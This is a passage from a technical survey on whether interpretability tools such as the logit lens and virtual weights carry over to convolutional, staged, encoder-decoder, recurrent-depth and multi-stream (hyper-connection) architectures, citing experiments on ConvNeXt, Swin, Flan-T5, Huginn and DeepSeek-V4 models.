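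The three designs do very differently on the four conditions for a shared space.

| Network | Same size | Identity shortcut | Nothing nonlinear on the carried state | Linear reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConvMixer | Yes | Around only half of each block | No: a GELU acts on it in every block | Yes |
| AlphaZero | Yes | Yes | No: a ReLU acts on every sum | Yes |
| Isotropic ConvNeXt | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, up to normalisation |

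A ConvMixer block computes

z′ = BN(GELU(D z)) + z, then z″ = BN(GELU(P z′))

where D is a depthwise convolution, which has a separate filter for each channel, P is a 1×1 convolution, BN is batch normalisation and GELU is a smoothed ReLU. The second step has no shortcut. Every block therefore ends the running sum, and P can put the channels in a new order. The output head accepts the state after any block, but nothing forces channel 40 to mean the same thing in two successive blocks. ConvMixer is in much the same position as the constant-width VGG whose accuracy fell to chance when Veit and colleagues deleted a layer.

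AlphaZero's whole network resembles a single stage of ResNet-50. Its head can take the state after the opening convolution or after any of the 19 blocks. Excluding the final state, that gives 19 intermediate states to decode, compared with two in ResNet-50. The ReLU applied to every sum still prevents an exact split into the blocks' contributions.

Isotropic ConvNeXt meets all four conditions. Its block computes

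h + W_out GELU(W_in LN(D h))

and its head averages the map, normalises the result and applies a linear classifier. The logit lens needs no adaptation: average the state after any block, normalise it and classify it. The weights between layers can also be traced. Let D_δ be the diagonal matrix that holds every channel's filter weight at an offset δ between two positions. Leaving normalisation aside, the direct connection from an early block to a later one at that offset is

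W_in D_δ W_out

A 7×7 filter gives 49 such matrices for each of the 153 pairs of blocks in the base model. This is simpler than in a transformer in one respect, because the filter's weights are the same for every image, whereas attention computes new weights between positions for each input.

Depthwise filters do favour particular coordinates, though, because each filter reads only one channel. If the first channel's filter detects vertical edges and the second's detects horizontal ones, compensating for a rotation that mixes the two channels requires a filter that reads both. The channels of isotropic ConvNeXt are therefore a preferred basis even though no nonlinear function acts on the stream, so a linear shortcut does not always mean the stream can be rotated freely.

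No study seems to have applied the logit lens to ConvMixer, isotropic ConvNeXt or a convolutional board-game network. McGrath and colleagues examined AlphaZero's convolutional network block by block in 2022, but they trained linear probes for human chess concepts instead of using the network's own head. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek applied the logit lens to a later Leela Chess Zero network in 2025, but that network is a transformer. Playing strength improved from layer to layer, though the ranking of candidate moves often changed abruptly, and some correct puzzle solutions appeared early and then vanished. The best evidence for convolutions at constant width still comes from the single-representation ResNet, whose readouts improved gradually over its ten blocks.

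### Attention with stages

Swin, a vision transformer that Microsoft researchers introduced in 2021, has four stages, like ResNet-50. The smallest version, Swin-T, divides a 224×224 image into patches of 4×4 pixels, which gives a 56×56 grid of vectors of width 96. Attention between all pairs of positions in this grid would take too much computation, so each position attends only within a 7×7 window. The later stages have grids of 28×28, 14×14 and 7×7, with widths of 192, 384 and 768.

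Patch merging connects the stages. It takes the four vectors in each 2×2 square, joins them into one vector of width 4C, normalises it and multiplies it by a learned 2C×4C matrix. If M₁ to M₄ are the four parts of that matrix, then, ignoring normalisation,

y = M₁x₁ + M₂x₂ + M₃x₃ + M₄x₄

ResNet-50's strided shortcut is the special case of Swin's merging in which three of the four parts of the matrix are zero. Swin uses every position, but it compresses 384 numbers into 192 at the first boundary, so it can't keep everything either. Swin's entire state passes through the merging matrix with no shortcut around it, whereas ResNet-50 has a residual branch alongside each projection.

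Swin-T's head takes a vector of 768 components, and only the last two of its twelve blocks produce vectors of that width. A first-stage vector could be padded with 672 zeros and multiplied by the head's matrix, but the result would not be meaningful. The order of the first-stage channels is as arbitrary as in ResNet-50, because the merging matrix can compensate for any reordering.

Swin meets all four conditions within a stage. It uses attention, applies no ReLU to its stream and normalises only the input to each layer, but the lens can still be used only on layers after the last stage boundary. Isotropic ConvNeXt doesn't use attention, and it has no stage boundaries to limit the lens.

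A similar boundary exists inside some multimodal language models. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) describes a language model preceded by a vision transformer. The network concatenates each 3×3 square of image vectors into one vector, which divides their number by nine, and an MLP then maps the result to the language model's width. The image vectors match the input width of the language model's unembedding only after that step.

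### Encoders and decoders

The original transformer has an encoder, which processes the input text, and a decoder, which produces the output one token at a time. The decoder has its own residual stream, which starts from the tokens produced so far. In each decoder layer, cross-attention computes queries from the decoder's state, computes keys and values from the encoder's final states, and adds its output to the decoder's stream. No shortcut connection carries an encoder state to the output head. The argument behind the logit lens therefore does not apply to encoder states, because if every later layer contributed nothing, the encoder's information would never reach the output.

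Langedijk, Mohebbi and colleagues (2023), in *DecoderLens*, solved this by using the whole decoder as the lens. They take the encoder's state after layer i, apply the encoder's final normalisation, and give it to the decoder in place of the last state:

DecoderLens(w, i) = Dec(f(Enc(w)_i))

where w is the input and f is the normalisation. The method needs no training and produces complete sentences. It relies on constant width only within the encoder, where the state after layer 3 has to fit the cross-attention weights that normally read the last layer. The encoder and decoder can differ. In one of the study's models, the encoder has a width of 128 and the decoder a width of 64.

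In one study, researchers asked three sizes of Google's language model Flan-T5 for the capitals of the 193 UN member states. When the country's name was in lower case, the last encoder layer gave the most correct answers. When the name was capitalised normally, a middle layer did better than the last one in all three models. The tokeniser splits 188 of the lower-case names into several tokens, compared with 87 of the capitalised ones. The researchers suggest that this explains the difference, because the encoder has to combine the tokens before it can find the capital.

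One model's readouts for Colombia first repeated the question, then gave Bogotá at layer 12, "Colombians are a very friendly people" at layer 16, Buenos Aires at layer 19, and Bogotá again at the last layer. This is hard to describe as gradual refinement, although the decoder can turn a small change in the encoder's state into a completely different sentence.

A second test shows how much of a readout comes from the decoder. Langedijk and colleagues trained small models to find truth values that satisfy a logical formula, such as "b is false and either c or a is true". Nearly all the readouts had the correct format, even those from the earliest layers, and the decoder still listed variables in the right order when it received random noise. About 29% of correctly formatted answers would be right by chance. Readouts from the embeddings and the first two layers were right no more often than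 that, while those from layers 3 and 4 were right much more often. For a formula in which exactly one of "not d" and "not a" must hold, the layer 3 readout made both a and d false, as though each variable had been processed separately, and the layer 4 readout was correct. A correctly formatted readout is therefore weak evidence about the encoder unless it is right more often than the decoder alone would be.

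DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash also has an "encoder" and a "decoder", but they are the lower and upper halves of a single stack of 40 layers. A generated token passes through both halves, so its state can reach the head by addition. In the decoder, the keys and values for attention over the full text come from the state after layer 20, and only those for nearby tokens come from the current layer. If layer 25 writes something at a distant position, layer 30 can't read it there directly. Most prompt tokens skip most of the decoder's computation, so they have few late states to decode.

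### Layers that run more than once

Some transformers apply the same layers repeatedly, which adds computation without adding weights. The state has to keep its width, because the output of one pass is the input of the next. These models might look ideal for the logit lens, since both the width and the weights stay the same from pass to pass.

Lu, Yang and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Latent Chain-of-Thought?* on Huginn-3.5B, a language model with two opening blocks, four recurrent blocks (R1 to R4) and two closing blocks (the coda). With 16 passes through the recurrent blocks, a token goes through 68 blocks. The researchers asked short arithmetic questions, such as (9 + 8) × 2, and told the model to answer without writing out its reasoning. They decoded each block's output with both the ordinary logit lens and a "coda lens", which first sends the state through the coda.

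| Output of | Logit lens | Coda lens |
|---|---|---|
| R1 | Mostly numbers | General words, such as "answer" |
| R4 | Unrelated words, such as "friendships" | Almost only numbers |

The average rank of the final answer therefore went up and down with every pass instead of improving steadily. Lu and colleagues conclude that researchers have to judge a lens separately for each layer. They suggest that R4 is unusual because its output feeds both the next pass and the coda.

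The design of Huginn supports this explanation. The model, built by Geiping and colleagues, begins each pass with a learned matrix that combines the previous state with the output of the opening blocks. Only this matrix and the coda read R4's output, and both can convert it, so R4 can leave the state in a form that the other blocks could not use. The matrix interrupts the identity shortcut as a projection in ResNet-50 does, but without changing the width.

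Lu and colleagues also used the lenses to look for reasoning that the model does not write out. If the model calculated 2 × 3 + 1 in steps, the intermediate result, 6, should become prominent before the answer, 7. On 67 questions that the model answered correctly, the intermediate result and the answer both rose quickly in the first few passes, with no clear delay between them. This is limited evidence against stepwise calculation, because the model answered only 19% of the original set correctly and the lens may miss steps that the model does not store as numbers.

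*Beyond the Training Horizon* reports much clearer readouts from smaller models, which repeat three blocks with a width of 256. In one task, the model receives a starting entity and a list of relations to follow, and is trained to predict only the final entity. One design adds the input embeddings to the state before every pass. There, the logit lens gave the correct intermediate entity after every pass at the position where the model answers, even on inputs of length 15, though training inputs were no longer than 12. In the other design, which embeds the input only once, each intermediate entity became readable at the position of the relation that leads to it.

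The model used these entities. In the second design, the researchers replaced the state at one position with a state from a problem with a different starting entity. The next entity changed to match the new start in 90.6% of 64 problems, and the final answer did so in 73.4%.

In the first design, a relation's state changes after the model has used that relation. Another experiment replaced an unused relation's state with its later, used version. The model then skipped that relation, and the share of correct steps fell to 9.4%. Adding a single direction to the used version raised the share to 93.8%, while adding a random direction of the same length left it at 9.4%. The state therefore encodes both which relation comes next and whether it is still available, which a list of likely tokens would not reveal.

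The difference between Huginn and the smaller models may simply reflect which layers normally follow the last pass. In the smaller models, the output head normally reads the state at the end of a pass. In Huginn, the coda comes between that state and the unembedding, and the coda lens produced numbers from almost all of R4's readouts. In both cases, the state at the end of a pass decoded well through those layers.

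### Several parallel streams

In GPT-2, the stream is as wide as the input to each layer. Hyper-connections, which Zhu and colleagues introduced in 2024, allow the state to be wider. At each position the network keeps n vectors of length d, called streams, which form an n×d matrix X. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) writes the update as

X_{l+1} = B_l X_l + C_l F_l(A_l X_l)

Here A_l combines the streams into one vector of length d as input to layer F_l, C_l sets how much of the layer's output goes into each stream, and B_l mixes the streams along the shortcut. With four streams, A and C have four numbers each and B has 16. The network recomputes them for every token from the current streams.

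Suppose there are two streams of one component each, holding 4 and 2, and A is (0.5, 0.25). The layer's input is 0.5 × 4 + 0.25 × 2 = 2.5. If B keeps 90% of each stream and adds 10% of the other, the streams become 3.8 and 2.2. If the layer outputs 3 and C is (1, 0), the output is added only to the first stream, so the new streams hold 6.8 and 2.2.

*xHC* (2026) explains that if B is unrestricted, the product of many mixing matrices can make signals grow or fade with depth. DeepSeek's version, manifold-constrained hyper-connections (mHC), therefore requires the entries of B to be nonnegative and every row and column to sum to 1. The network approximates such a matrix by making all the entries positive and then rescaling the columns and rows in turn 20 times.

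DeepSeek has released three models with mHC: V4-Pro (1.6 trillion parameters), V4-Flash (284 billion) and V4.1-Flash. *Motif 3* (2026) describes another language model with a modified mHC and four streams. *Hyperloop Transformers* (2026) combines parallel streams with repeated layers and writes to the streams after each loop. mHC can also be used without attention. *mHC-SSM* (2026) applies it to a small state-space model, which carries information along a text through a recurrent calculation.

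All the streams must share one set of coordinates. B can add component 300 of one stream to component 300 of another, but not to component 301. A projection in ResNet-50, by contrast, mixes the channels of a single state. The layers could absorb a rotation shared by every stream, as they do in an ordinary transformer, but if each stream had its own rotation, A would add vectors written in different coordinates. *Spectral-Sphere-Constrained Hyper-Connections* (2026) describes Frac-Connections as a variant that splits one stream into chunks to save memory traffic. This variant is an exception because mixing chunks moves content from one component to another.

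### What a lens has to combine

The unembedding of an mHC model takes one vector of length d, but an intermediate state has n of them. According to Raschka, who publishes diagrams of language-model architectures, V4-Pro has a separate head that combines its four streams before the final normalisation. The closest equivalent of the logit lens would pass an intermediate state through that head. If the head's weights depend on the state, they might not suit a state from an early layer.

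The sum of the streams is an attractive alternative. Let s_l be that sum. Because each column of B adds up to 1, mixing moves content between streams without changing the total, so

s_{l+1} = s_l + c_l F_l(A_l X_l)

where c_l is the sum of the entries of C_l. This is an ordinary residual stream with an identity shortcut, apart from the factor c_l. In the example above, the streams add up to 6 before the layer and to 9 after it, and the difference is the layer's output of 3. The formula is only approximate in practice, because the rescaling stops after 20 rounds.

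The sum leaves out part of the state, however. The streams (4, 2) and (2, 4) have the same sum, but a layer that reads mainly the first stream will treat them differently. The head may also weight the streams unequally. In that case, the later mixing matrices matter for a lens even if the later layers add nothing, because they determine how much of each stream's content reaches the streams the head weights most heavily.

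Virtual weights need a smaller correction. As *Depth Memory* (2026) notes, each update is a matrix of rank 1, which means that a layer writes the same vector to every stream at different strengths. For an early layer l and a later layer m, the direct connection is therefore g W_in W_out, with

g = A_m B_{m−1} … B_{l+1} C_l

Because g is a single number, it scales the whole connection without changing its pattern. If the early layer writes only to the first stream and the later one reads with weights of 0.1 and 0.8, g is 0.1 without mixing. One mixing step with the B from the example raises it to 0.09 + 0.08 = 0.17. Two layers with the same width can be almost disconnected because they use different streams. Since g also changes from token to token, the weights alone no longer determine the strength of a connection.

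In V4.1-Flash, each block instead reads the streams with the weights A that the network computed one block earlier, which lets it handle the state in a single pass through memory. Altering the state just before a block therefore changes the contents of the streams but not how that block combines them.

### How trained models use their streams

In *Ablate and Rescue*, Peng, Rai and colleagues (2026) argue that most interpretability methods assume a single stream and don't transfer directly to mHC. They trained and released a 781-million-parameter model with four streams to test what each stream does. They set two streams to zero at one layer, restored one of them, and measured how much of the damage to the predictions disappeared. When they removed streams 1 and 3, restoring stream 3 undid 82.4% of the damage on average, and restoring stream 1 undid 66.6%. The two streams were often similar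 by CKA, so similar streams are not always interchangeable. The model was weak and passed a check of what it knew on only 65 of 21,919 factual prompts, so a better-trained one might behave differently.

*Analyzing Stream Collapse in Hyper-Connections* (Alimaskina, Molodtsov and Beznosikov, 2026) reports that the layers of small four-stream models mostly read from and wrote to a single stream. That stream also had the largest norm and held most of the interpretable features. After the early layers, B was close to the identity, and fixing it to the identity in five layers out of six hardly changed perplexity on text like the training data (from 26.22 to 25.93 in the medium model). Decoding the dominant stream should therefore be much like decoding GPT-2.

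That shortcut would not work on V4-Flash, which Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) examined in *How Does mHC Use Its Residual Streams?* A typical attention or feed-forward layer used about two of the four streams, but which two changed through the network. Streams 0 and 1 were the main source for 32 of the 44 sublayers in the first half, and streams 2 and 3 were the main source for 36 of the 42 in the second half. The average cosine between two streams was about 0.40 after the first layer. Because the streams point in clearly different directions, a lens on stream 0 could give very different readouts from a lens on stream 3.

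Zhao and colleagues also replaced the mixing matrices with the identity. Doing this in layers 0 to 21 raised perplexity by 41%, but doing it in layers 22 to 42 raised it by only 1.9%. Replacing each early matrix with its average over many tokens raised perplexity by just 0.2%, so the early mixing is important but hardly needs to depend on the token. A researcher could treat the early mixing as a fixed matrix in the formula for g and ignore most of the late mixing, which leaves the reading and writing weights as the main parts that vary with the token.

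Training can also make streams specialise in different tasks. Agarwal, Maitri and colleagues (2026), in *Objective-Specialized Residual Streams in Manifold-Constrained Hyper-Connections*, added two or four streams to the text encoder ModernBERT and trained it for two kinds of search, one matching words and the other matching meanings. When each task had its own streams, the average search score rose from 0.431 to 0.449 with two streams, and the streams for different tasks became dissimilar only in the final layers. When both tasks read the average of all the streams, the streams stayed similar to the end. The benefit remained when B was fixed to the identity, so the specialisation came from how the layers read and wrote. Because separate streams diverge late, a lens built from one task's head would work worst on the other task's streams just before the output.
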